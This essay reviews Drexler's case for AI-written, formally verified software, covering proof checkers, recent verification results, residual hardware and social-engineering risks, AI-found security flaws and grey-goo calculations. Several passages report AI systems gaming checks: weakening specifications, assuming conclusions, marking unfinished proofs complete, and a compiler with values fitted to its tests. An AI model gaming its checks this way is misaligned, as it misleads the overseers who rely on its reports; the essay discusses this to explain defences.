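Perfect software needs no new machines, whereas Drexler's nanofactories depend on machines that nobody yet knows how to build. In *Breaking Software Bottlenecks*, Drexler asks what would follow if people could develop flawless software "easily, quickly, and at scale". Today, software is slow and expensive to write, hard to change and often insecure. Drexler thinks people who expect this to continue never seriously consider some important options, such as rebuilding faulty infrastructure or deploying complex new systems quickly.

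In one of his examples, an organisation could let an AI that it does not trust search confidential records for signs of a threat. The AI could report its findings only through a program proven to release nothing that the privacy rules forbid.

Drexler proposes that AI should write each program together with a mathematical proof that it works. Writing code faster than people do would not be enough to make software free of faults, because the AI would also make mistakes faster.

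### How to prove a program correct

Formal verification has four steps:

1. People, perhaps with an AI's help, write a specification in a language in which every phrase has an exact mathematical meaning.
2. A person or an AI writes the program.
3. A person or an AI writes a proof, a chain of small logical steps leading to the conclusion that the program always meets the specification.
4. A separate program, the checker, goes through the proof and rejects it if any step breaks the rules of logic.

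The first three steps produce a specification, an implementation and a proof, which *AlgoVeri* (2026), a test of AI-written verified programs, treats as the three parts of a verified program.

The fourth step makes it safe to accept proofs from an AI that nobody trusts. A proof may be a million lines long, but the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, says in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a few thousand lines of code are enough for such a checker. Slides from Lean (2026) list separate Lean checkers written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, so a mistake in one would probably show up as a difference between their results.

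Finding a proof is much harder than checking it. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2025) compares finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking the proof to confirming that it is a needle.

A sound proof checker rejects any false step, but an AI can still try to change what it has to prove. It might weaken the specification, add the conclusion as an assumption or mark an unfinished proof as complete. Researchers therefore lock the specification before the AI starts, and reject proofs that contain gaps or unapproved assumptions. They also need checks that the AI cannot influence. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes several faults in software that AI agents wrote and verified. Each fault had passed the agent's own checks before independent reviews and tests exposed it.

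### A worked example: sorting a list

Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts a list of numbers from smallest to largest. The obvious specification is that the output must be in order:

output[i] ≤ output[j] whenever i < j

This is not enough. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so a program that throws away its input and returns an empty list meets the specification. The checker would accept a proof of this, and the proof would be valid. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input:

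count(v, output) = count(v, input) for every number v

Here count(v, L) is the number of times v appears in the list L. Counting matters because a program that turned 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 would keep every distinct value but lose one of the 3s. With both conditions, each input list has exactly one correct output.

Insertion sort is a simple program that meets them. It takes the numbers one at a time and puts each into a second list, just before the first number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The proof rests on two facts:

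- If the second list was in order before an insertion, it is still in order afterwards, because everything before the new number is smaller and everything after it is at least as large.
- Each insertion adds one copy of the new number and removes nothing.

The second list starts out empty, so it starts in order. The first fact means that it stays in order throughout, and the second fact means that it ends up with exactly the items in the input. This kind of argument, called mathematical induction, covers lists of every length.

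No amount of testing could do the same. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ different lists of ten 32-bit numbers (a common size in computing), far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so testers can try only a tiny sample.

Neither condition requires the program to be fast. A program that tried every arrangement of the list until it found one in order would also meet the specification, even though a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements. De Moura points out that a slow program can still be useful: if it is obviously correct, it can serve as the specification. An AI can then write a fast program and prove that the two always give the same output.

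### Why Rice's theorem does not rule this out

Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, seems to make perfect software impossible. It states that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program has a given behaviour, such as sorting a list correctly, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do.

Suppose a program could determine whether any other program sorts correctly. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P and then sorts the list. The new program sorts correctly only if P finishes. The checking program could therefore determine whether any program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case.

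But a developer only needs to prove their own program correct, which doesn't require a method that works for every program. To sort a list, for example, they can write one sorting program and prove that one correct. The checker receives the proof along with the program and only has to decide whether the proof is valid. It will reject a correct program that comes with a bad proof, but the developer can then write a better proof or a program that is easier to prove correct. Drexler notes in a footnote that people use formal methods to develop code and proofs together, "not to attempt to prove theorems about arbitrary code".

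AI agents already use this freedom. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents specifications for whole collections of code. In five cases, an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler but less efficient one of its own. The agents proved all 250 specifications for these simpler versions, but only 201 when they had to use the original algorithms.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. A program could therefore be correct even though nobody can prove it correct within a given system. This rarely matters in practice, because programmers usually have a reason for choosing an algorithm, and they can write that reason out in full as a proof.

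### Twenty person-years for one kernel

For decades the main obstacle was labour. In 2009 a group in Australia completed a proof of seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, says the microkernel had 8,700 lines of C code. The proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, or 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for every line of the program. An American defence programme later used seL4 on an autonomous helicopter, where it kept untrusted software from interfering with critical parts.

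A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor, and a faulty one can introduce errors into a correct program. CompCert, a C compiler by the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy and his colleagues, comes with a proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines.

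The effort made CompCert more reliable. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported testing C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, but about six years of processor time spent testing CompCert revealed no wrong translations by its verified parts.

Few others followed. Kleppmann, a computer scientist, guesses that a few hundred people in the world knew how to write such proofs, and says that for most systems the proofs would have cost more than the bugs they prevented. *Why software has bugs* argues similarly that faultless software is possible but most customers will not pay for it. Processor makers do pay for formal verification, because a chip that does not work is worthless, and processors with about a billion transistors usually have no bugs.

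The kernel of Linux, a widely used operating system, has about 40 million lines of code. At seL4's rate, proving it correct would take about 92,000 person-years, or three centuries for 300 specialists.

### The case for letting AI write the proofs

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. Language models were becoming good at writing proofs, and invalid proofs hardly matter, because the checker rejects them and the model can try again. AI also makes verification more necessary, since people cannot carefully review all the code it writes. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. He expected the hard part to become writing the right specification, though this is still much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

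De Moura adds that an AI can fit its code to the tests. His example is a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It could compile Linux, but he says it contained fixed values chosen to pass the tests. A proof covers every input, so a program can't pass by preparing for particular ones. De Moura also argues that proofs make it safer to combine programs. Two parts that each pass their own tests may still fail together, but if each is proved to meet a shared specification, their combination is correct too.

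He wants programmers to rebuild the most widely used software in this way, starting with encryption, compression, databases and compilers. The argument is strong for such software because people largely agree on what it should do, but weaker for programs whose users have not yet decided what they want.

### How well AI now writes proofs

Progress since then has been fast. In November 2025 Tegmark reported that AI, given only a specification, could write both a program and a proof of its correctness in 82 per cent of tests in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but in only 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean.

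Less than a year later, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, came close to perfect scores on several Lean tests using Anthropic's Fable 5 without extra training. Their system lets an AI agent hand parts of a proof to other agents, sometimes more than 300. The next table compares its results with the best results two other groups reported for specialised proof models in early 2026. These tests supply the program and the specification, so the AI has to write only the proof.

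| Test | Specialised models, early 2026 | Ganguly and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 69% | 189 of 189 |
| *AlgoVeri* | 62% | 77 of 77 |
| CLEVER | 54% | 113 of 143 |
| NTP4VC, from industrial software | 3% | 597 of 600 |
| AEGIS, a new and harder test | – | 1,054 of 2,000 |

The October scores for the first four tests include cases in which the AI proved a statement false, and there were nine of these on NTP4VC. The improvement on VERINA is smaller than it appears in the table, because a system from the company Harmonic had already proved or disproved 183 of the 189 statements in 2025. The AI may have seen some of the problems in training, but it still had to produce proofs that the checker accepted.

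AEGIS is a better guide to what remains difficult. The team had AI write ordinary Rust programs for coding-competition problems and then translated them into Lean. Proofs about such programs must handle details that mathematicians can ignore, such as numbers too large for the computer's memory cells. Given 30 minutes per statement, the system proved 84 per cent of statements about edge cases but only 31 per cent of explicit contracts, which set out what a program requires and guarantees. Some of the unproved statements may be false.

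*Vero*, which tested agents on whole collections of code, required them to write both programs and proofs. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, proved 87 per cent of the specifications in 90 minutes but completed only 27 of the 43 collections, because a single unproved specification meant that the whole collection failed. Successful agents mostly built up intermediate results and used them in many proofs. Many of the unfinished cases needed a general insight that the agent never found. Newer models have since superseded all those tested.

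AI can also complete some of the hardest proofs about programs. Iris is a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Experts can spend days proving one of its lemmas, or intermediate results. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave an ordinary coding agent up to 30 attempts at each lemma. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in the framework's core and another 217 about Rust's standard libraries. Earlier AI systems had proved between 12 and 48 per cent of the results in easier collections. Human proofs of Iris were already public, so the model may have learned from them. That cannot explain the whole improvement, because the earlier systems also worked on published software.

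### Complete programs

In early 2026 Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, had Anthropic's Claude rewrite zlib in that language. Zlib is a compression library that countless programs use. Claude also proved that decompressing compressed data always gives back the original:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

The first version of the theorem covered only data smaller than one gibibyte (about a billion bytes). By June it covered data up to any size limit the user sets. According to a talk summary by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), the work took about a week and 32,000 lines of proof. Like the first sorting specification, the equation is incomplete, because a program that left the data unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. However, the new version of the program also passed zlib's existing tests, which makes such a failure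 very unlikely.

The largest complete system for which AI has written a proof appears to be xv6, a small operating system that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich directed Claude agents that proved its kernel and several of its programs correct (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). The proof implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the computer can reply only with "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. This holds even if the power fails or several processors are working at once.

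The proof applies to the finished machine instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The developers of xv6 had not designed it for verification, and the work uncovered 11 bugs in it, some of which could crash the kernel.

Other projects have needed even less human effort or covered more kinds of system. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote specifications and proofs for three existing codebases with almost no human help. The agents produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot, though the number of theorems does not measure how much of each program is covered.

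In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports that one person with ordinary AI subscriptions produced a verified compiler, a small verified operating program and a processor design in five weeks. Only about a third of the memory elements in the first version of the processor came from proved designs. Hickey concludes that verification now saves work, because one person can accept what many agents produce without reading their proofs. This seems right for specialists like Hickey, who can tell whether a specification means what it should.

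### What a proof costs now

Comparing xv6 with seL4 gives an idea of how far the cost has fallen.

| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 8,700 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Proof for each line of program | 23 lines | 240 lines |
| Human work | 20 person-years | Two people for 102 days |

If both people worked on xv6 throughout, they spent a little over half a person-year, about 1/36 of the time the seL4 group spent. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes AI-written security software, estimates a similar reduction, by a factor of 20 to 40.

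The comparison is only approximate. The seL4 group had to work out how to verify a kernel at all, and its proof shows that the program does everything in its specification. The xv6 proof rules out wrong output but does not guarantee that the system will ever produce output. But it covers several processors running at once, which the seL4 proof did not.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for AI subscriptions, or about 45 cents for each line of the program. This excludes their own time and the several computers they rented. The subscriptions probably also cost less than the computing they covered. The agents read about 174 billion tokens (words or parts of words), mostly text they had already read. At 50 cents per million tokens, the reading alone would have cost about $87,000.

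Keeping a proof up to date has also become quick. Any change to xv6 alters the machine instructions, so the proofs have to be repaired each time. People would have had to do this by hand, but an agent typically did it in 35 minutes.

But people still made the most important decisions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich gave the agents 6,058 instructions, half of them no longer than 13 words. The agents were good at completing proofs but poor at choosing the right concepts. On the file system, for example, they reasoned about the raw contents of the disk until the researchers made them define files and directories. Several times an agent worked for days without getting closer to a proof, and the researchers had to start again with a clearer goal.

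If this guidance grew in proportion to the size of the program, a proof of Linux would still take about 3,400 person-years. The figure could be higher, because the parts of a large program affect one another, or lower, because later proofs can reuse earlier ones. An AI that chose concepts as well as experts do could spare people most of this work, and a superintelligence should be able to do so.

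### Why perfect software should come first

An AI working on a proof finds out almost immediately whether a step is valid, whereas a trial of an ageing treatment takes months or years. In Ganguly and colleagues' system, a computer that has already loaded Lean's mathematical library takes about 0.2 seconds to check a piece of a proof. At that rate, one computer could run about 750 checks in two and a half minutes, which is roughly the number of reactions attempted in CBN's main papers on mechanosynthesis.

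Checking a whole system takes longer. The complete xv6 proof takes 81 minutes to check on a 24-core machine, although a later version in Lean is about five times as fast. Most of the work can run in parallel, because the agents proved each function separately. If checking time grew in proportion to the program, checking a proof of Linux would take one such machine about 11 months, but a thousand machines could finish in about eight hours.

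Fast checking also helps AI improve. Drexler compares learning to write proofs to learning the board game Go, except that the player can take back any number of moves. A bad step wastes only computer time, and every finished proof is a reliable example for training the next model. Researchers in ageing and mechanosynthesis have no comparable way to produce large amounts of data without a laboratory.

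The mathematics is unlikely to be the main difficulty. AI systems have already solved famous open problems, and most proofs about programs are long and detailed but do not need such deep ideas.

People would still have to decide what they want, which Drexler thinks will often take little time. Nearly everyone wants a program not to crash or let intruders in, so an AI could assume these requirements without asking. When replacing an existing program, the AI could base most of the specification on what the old program does. Only new functions would need long discussions, in which the AI could ask questions, point out unintended consequences and demonstrate simulated versions.

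A superintelligence could therefore start at once on a faultless compiler or encryption library, but before building a new hospital records system it would have to wait for doctors, patients and regulators to agree on what the system should do.

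## What proved software would still leave open to failure and attack

Even if everyone agreed what a hospital records system should do, a proof that it did so would not protect the hospital from every failure or attack. The proof shows that the program meets its specification as long as certain assumptions hold, for example that the disk keeps whatever the program writes to it. Other programs or the hardware may break those assumptions, and the specification may leave out something users want. A thief may also trick a doctor into revealing a password.

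### Faults at the edges of a proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for faults in three programs that already had machine-checked proofs. All three were distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data so that the service survives if one of them fails. The team found 16 bugs:

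| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code connecting the program to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specifications | 2 | One specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Tools for checking proofs | 3 | When the proving software crashed, another tool reported that the program had passed |

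In one of the 11 cases, the failing code came from the proved part of the program, but the proof did not cover its memory use. When a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, the server helping it ran out of memory and crashed.

The specification that allowed repeated requests had not caused any harm, because the program itself discarded duplicates. The researchers changed seven lines to turn this off, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug. But people who relied on the proof could easily have assumed that it covered duplicates. If the requests were payments and the program did not discard duplicates, some customers might have paid twice.

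The proofs worked very well where they applied. In more than eight months of searching, the team found no mistakes in the proved systems' protocols, the rules that keep the computers in agreement. A sample of one year's bug reports for four unproved systems in practical use contained 12 such mistakes. The comparison is rough, because the proved systems were research prototypes with fewer features. But there is good reason to expect a difference, because a mistake in proved code survives only if the specification or the checking tools contain a second mistake that happens to hide it.

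The University of Utah's tests of the proved compiler CompCert gave a similar result. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports six bugs in a part of CompCert that the proof did not cover. One of them produced a program that evaluated "−1 is less than 1" as false. Two others arose because the description of a processor set no limit on a number that had to fit into 16 bits. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to more of the compiler.

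Extending proofs this way removes many of the edges, and the xv6 proof already reaches down to the machine instructions. Specifications are harder to check, because nobody can prove that a specification includes everything people want. Fonseca and colleagues suggest deliberately breaking a program to see whether it still passes verification. Their tool made random changes to the program whose specification lacked a rule about duplicates. It took an average of between 18 and about 8,000 attempts, depending on the function altered, to find a change that exposed the gap. An AI could run such tests on every function and ask users about each change that passed.

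### Hardware that leaks or flips bits

A program can give the right answer and still reveal a secret by how long it takes. Suppose a program compares a guess with an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. It meets the specification "accept the right password and no other", but it takes slightly longer to reject a guess with more correct letters at the start. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters, but an attacker who could measure the delays accurately would need at most 26 guesses for each letter, or 208 in all.

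Programmers can prevent this leak by always comparing all eight letters, and can add that rule to the specification. Leaks inside the processor are harder to rule out. To save time, modern processors begin work they may not need, and this can leave traces that another program can detect by timing its own work. Drexler notes that even the proved microkernel seL4 keeps programs from reading one another's data only if the processor allows no timing attacks.

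Data in memory can also change without any program writing to it. Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge, which leaks away unless the chip keeps refreshing it. In 2014 researchers described an effect, now called Rowhammer, in which repeatedly reading one row of memory cells can flip some of the bits in neighbouring rows. A hostile program can use this to alter data that it has no permission to change, even though every instruction does what the processor's manual describes. Memory that detects and corrects errors makes such attacks harder but does not prevent all of them.

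Engineers can prove that a chip's logical design is correct, but they need physics to predict how its cells will behave. They also have to trust that the factory followed the design. Drexler thinks today's supply chains leave attackers real opportunities to tamper with chips. He suggests that nanofactories, if anyone builds them, could eventually solve this problem, because a single factory could make each chip and check its own work.

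### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, attributes the theft to North Korean hackers. They first gained access in June, through a sham job interview and a software tool they had tampered with, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Over the following months they reached the computers of the engineers who develop Binance's wallets, which hold its customers' money. The theft itself took minutes. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that the hackers also used one of Binance's own AI tools.

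Proofs might have stopped the tampered tool from doing damage, but they could not have made the engineer suspicious of the interview. Once thieves control an engineer's computer, they can send instructions that look exactly like the engineer's own. A wallet program proved correct would carry them out, as its specification requires.

A better specification could still have limited the loss. If the program had allowed no more than $100 million to leave in an hour, stealing $6.3 billion would have taken 63 hours, and staff would probably have noticed. But somebody has to think of such a rule beforehand, and it would sometimes delay honest customers. The rule would also be useless if one engineer's account could change it.

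### AI models have no complete specification

An AI tool like Binance's is hard to secure by proof. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can state exactly what it should do. Two conditions are enough to specify sorting, but "help the engineers and never help an impostor" has no exact definition. Researchers have proved narrow facts about small networks, for example that slight changes to a particular picture will not change the label the network gives it, but these proofs fall far short of showing that a model is safe.

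An aligned superintelligence might write perfect software, but nobody could use the same method to prove that the superintelligence itself was aligned.

Developers can instead prove things about the ordinary software around a model. Drexler recommends object capabilities, a design in which each part of a system can use only what another part has explicitly given it. If a coding assistant had no access to the wallet keys, a hacker who took it over could not use it to steal them. This protects well when a tool needs little access, but much less well when a tool needs broad access to be useful, and many companies will want tools of the second kind.

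### Replacing old software

Most software already in use has no proof, and often no specification either. Sometimes even the source code, the version that programmers write and read, is missing, and only the finished program remains. By October 2026, according to the news site 404 Media, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, work that had previously taken teams of volunteers years.

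This task suits AI because the result is easy to check. The AI writes source code that might have produced the game, a compiler translates it, and a computer compares the output with the original. If every byte matches, the two programs are the same. But an exact copy has all the original's faults, so the new source code is only a starting point for writing a specification and a better program.

A corrected program cannot match the original byte for byte, so developers have to compare what the two programs do. Yang and colleagues tested compilers in a similar way, by comparing the results several of them gave for the same program. When one compiler disagreed with the rest, they suspected that one, and they never saw two unrelated compilers make the same mistake. With only an old program and a new one, there is no majority, so somebody has to decide whether each difference is a fault in the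 new program, a fault in the old one or a change that nobody minds.

Some programs also depend on old faults in other programs. If a payroll program has always rounded a figure wrongly, the accounting program that reads its output may correct for this, and a payroll program that rounded properly would then cause errors. Drexler proposes replacing whole systems from the bottom up, so that only the behaviour people see has to stay roughly the same. He thinks users would accept moderate changes, as they do with any new release. This plan is sensible for a phone or an office computer, but harder to carry out for a bank whose systems exchange data with thousands of others it does not own.

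The new software also has to reach the machines. Many routers, factory controllers and medical devices are hard to update, and some cannot receive updates. Owners may be slow to install updates too. Kleppmann observes that users, not developers, bear most of the cost of bugs. Even if an AI wrote the replacements for free, someone would have to pay to install and test them.

### Faults found and faults fixed in 2026

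By mid-November 2026, public catalogues listed about 100,000 newly disclosed security flaws for the year, more than twice the 48,150 for all of 2025. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck, a company that sells data on such flaws, says most of the new ones were found using AI. Attackers have exploited about 1.4 per cent, a share that VulnCheck says has stayed stable. If so, the number of exploited flaws would also have roughly doubled. Researchers at Cisco Talos found a smaller rise of 37 per cent in additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.

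People have not been able to fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs and reports flaws to the programs' maintainers. The next table combines figures from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) with those that Anthropic (2026) published in November.

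| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day, and maintainers released about three patches a day. At that rate, the maintainers would need almost four years to deal with the remaining reports, even if no more arrived.

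VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count, 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted only flaws with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every flaw maintainers have released a fix for, whether or not they replied to the report, so it measures repairs better.

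The backlog is probably smaller than it looks, because some reports are wrong. Outside security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent more than half of its reports to maintainers without that check. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe security flaws and six described minor ones. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic.

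Anthropic blames the delay on the limited number of people who can check reports and then design and install patches. Better AI could do much of this work by sending each report with a corrected program and a proof that the correction removes the flaw and changes nothing else. Maintainers would then be spared most of the checking. But a released patch protects nobody until users install it, and Anthropic's figures do not measure how many have.

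### Whether perfect software would end hacking

The main reason to expect defenders to win eventually is that a program has a finite number of faults, and each one that developers remove is gone for good. Cisco's researchers expect the surge in new flaws to level off once AI has worked through the old code. But finding and fixing faults is not enough if developers keep adding new ones. Suppose they add *a* faults a year and fix a share *f* of the existing ones. The number of faults eventually settles at

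N = a ÷ f

With 100 new faults a year and half of the existing ones fixed, the program ends up with 200. Fixing 90 per cent a year lowers this only to about 111. Proofs instead reduce *a* to zero for every kind of fault that the specification forbids. If a proof correctly shows that no input can cause a certain failure, no attacker, not even a superintelligence, can find such an input.

Even an incomplete specification would prevent many attacks. About two thirds of the catalogued flaws that Anthropic lists publicly are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space reserved for it or uses memory it has already released. An AI could rule these out without consulting anybody. Many of the others, such as faulty permission checks, depend on who is supposed to have access, which only the owner can say.

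The opposing argument is that attackers would turn to whatever remained unproved. They could exploit hardware, which is slow and expensive to replace, or old systems that nobody had updated. They could also deceive more people. A convincing fake interview takes skill and patience, but AI could conduct thousands at once. Defenders could use AI to check callers and messages, but employees might ignore its warnings.

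Perfect software would not end hacking, but it would probably make the largest attacks rarer. A fault in a popular program can expose every computer that runs it, while deceiving an engineer usually exposes one company. Hardware faults could still allow very large attacks, because millions of computers may share the same chip.

The changeover could be more dangerous than either the present or the end state. A patch reveals the fault it repairs to anyone who compares the old version with the new one. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that hackers are getting better at using AI to examine patches and attack computers that have not installed them. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. As AI speeds up these attacks, owners will have less time to install patches. Giving defenders the best AI first, as Glasswing does, helps only if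 they can install the fixes before attackers have similar AI.

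## Self-replicating machines and the defences against them

A computer worm can copy itself only onto machines that people have already built, but a physical replicator in the open would build its own machinery from whatever materials it found there. Freitas and Merkle trace concern about such machines back to a lecture that the physicist Freeman Dyson gave in 1972. The danger would come less from armies than from small groups, lone hobbyists and careless laboratories.

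### Grey goo and active shields

Drexler, in *Engines of Creation*, imagined artificial "plants" that captured sunlight as efficiently as the solar cells of 1986 and could crowd out real plants, leaving animals with nothing to eat. Tough artificial "bacteria" could do worse, spreading on the wind like pollen and turning the living world to dust within days. People who discussed nanotechnology came to call this threat "grey goo". Drexler took the name to mean that machines could wipe out life without being more interesting or valuable than a weed, not that they would be grey. He concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers".

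As a defence, Drexler proposed the active shield, a network of small machines that would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. He saw that it would have to withstand intelligent people trying to defeat it, as well as nature and careless users. He therefore suggested that engineers run both sides of an arms race in the laboratory until they found a defence that reliably won.

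Researchers might be able to experiment with assemblers safely in a sealed laboratory. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* describes Drexler's idea for one. To a machine a micrometre across, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall kilometres thick to a person, and a spark of static electricity could burn the machine up. This is a good way to contain an experiment, but it doesn't protect against people who choose to work outside such a laboratory.

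### Heat as a speed limit

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated in detail how fast grey goo could spread, which Drexler had not done. "Global ecophagy" is his term for machines consuming all life on the Earth's surface. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) raised several concerns about the paper but thanked Freitas for bringing "hard numbers" to a debate that had mostly been conducted in general terms.

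Freitas estimates that the total mass of living things is about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Living things would be a better raw material for replicators than ordinary rock because they contain both carbon and energy, while rock contains very little usable energy. If each machine copied itself every 100 seconds and nothing slowed the process, a single machine and its copies could in theory consume all living things in about two hours.

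Wind would take nearly a month to carry self-replicating machines from one place to the whole planet, although *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* points out that this delay disappears if they spread before they begin to do damage. A shortage of materials might also slow them down. The nanomachine designs that Freitas examined contain much more sulphur than living things do, which could make copying up to 41 times slower.

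Heat is a stricter limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of new machines would give off about 100 megajoules. If a kilogram of replicators copied itself every 100 seconds, it would give off a megawatt, and a tonne of them would give off as much heat as a large power station. Satellites with infrared cameras could detect that heat. Slower replicators would be cooler and harder to spot, but defenders would have more time to find them.

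The same heat would eventually warm the whole planet. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets hotter. For any given temperature, Freitas can therefore calculate the shortest time in which the replicators could double for the last time:

t = E ÷ (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

E is the heat released during that doubling, R is the Earth's radius and T is its surface temperature in kelvin. S is the heat from the Sun, ε measures how well the surface radiates heat, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. In Freitas's best-known result, replicators that warmed the planet by only 4 °C would need about 20 months to finish consuming the biosphere.

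That figure appears to be too long because it was calculated from too much heat. Reproducing it requires an E of 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter on Earth, or 5 × 10²³ joules. But the last doubling would produce only half of the machines, and Freitas estimates that all the machines together could weigh at most 23 per cent as much as the life they consumed, since only that share of it is carbon. These two corrections reduce E to about 6 × 10²² joules. The lower figure is also more plausible because Freitas estimates that burning every living thing would release only about 10²³ joules.

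| Warming during the last doubling | Time, from Freitas's figures | Time, with the smaller amount of heat |
|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 20 months | 2 months |
| 19 °C | 4 months | 2 weeks |
| Until water boils | 2 weeks | 2 days |

While heat limited the replicators, each doubling would take about twice as long as the one before, so this period would last about twice as long as its last doubling. At 4 °C of warming, that is about four months. Freitas chose 4 °C because it is roughly the warming climatologists would notice at once, but a sudden rise of 1 °C would be obvious too. Replicators that kept the warming below 1 °C would need about nine months for the last doubling alone.

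Freitas estimates that plants could replace between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter each year, so replicators that consumed it more slowly than this might never outpace natural growth.

His main conclusion still holds after the correction. Replicators could not physically consume the living world in hours without producing enormous heat. But people would have four months to invent a defence instead of 20, so they would need to have one ready in advance.

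### When the warning is only hours

Freitas also considers replicators that would grow on bare rock or the seabed before attacking living things. On rock, using sunlight, they would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of all life. On the seabed, they would warm the water measurably once they weighed about 20,000 tonnes in total, after using less than a billionth of the carbon in the oceans.

The hardest case is replicators that float in the air and live on sunlight and the gases around them. Freitas thinks they would be very difficult to build but possible in theory. He calculates that they could block out the Sun in two days. Instruments would detect the change when sunlight had dimmed by 1 per cent, about 3.5 hours before the light disappeared.

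Better instruments would help little, because the population would grow by the same factor every hour. An instrument a million times as sensitive would add only about ten and a half hours of warning. However, the two-day figure is too pessimistic in another respect, because it ignores the weeks that wind would take to carry the machines around the world from a single place. People near that place would see the sky darken well before everyone else.

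Freitas proposes a fleet of defensive machines that cannot copy themselves and that together would carry a very fine net around the Earth. The fleet would weigh 88,000 tonnes, with 88 kilograms at each of a million sites, and would take about a day to sweep the atmosphere once. He calculates that about 40 replicators would be hiding inside each bird. Because a sweep would take longer than the 3.5 hours the replicators might need to block the sunlight, the net might not stop them in time. It could still catch up afterwards, because replicators multiply more slowly once they shade one another.

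Freitas says every scenario he examined allows early detection. For the airborne case, this is true only if the fleet is already in place and can launch almost immediately.

### What favours each side

An attacker can choose the time and place, and needs to succeed only once. The risk also grows with the number of possible attackers. If 10,000 groups could release a dangerous replicator, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, the chance of at least one release would be about 1 per cent a year, or 63 per cent over a century.

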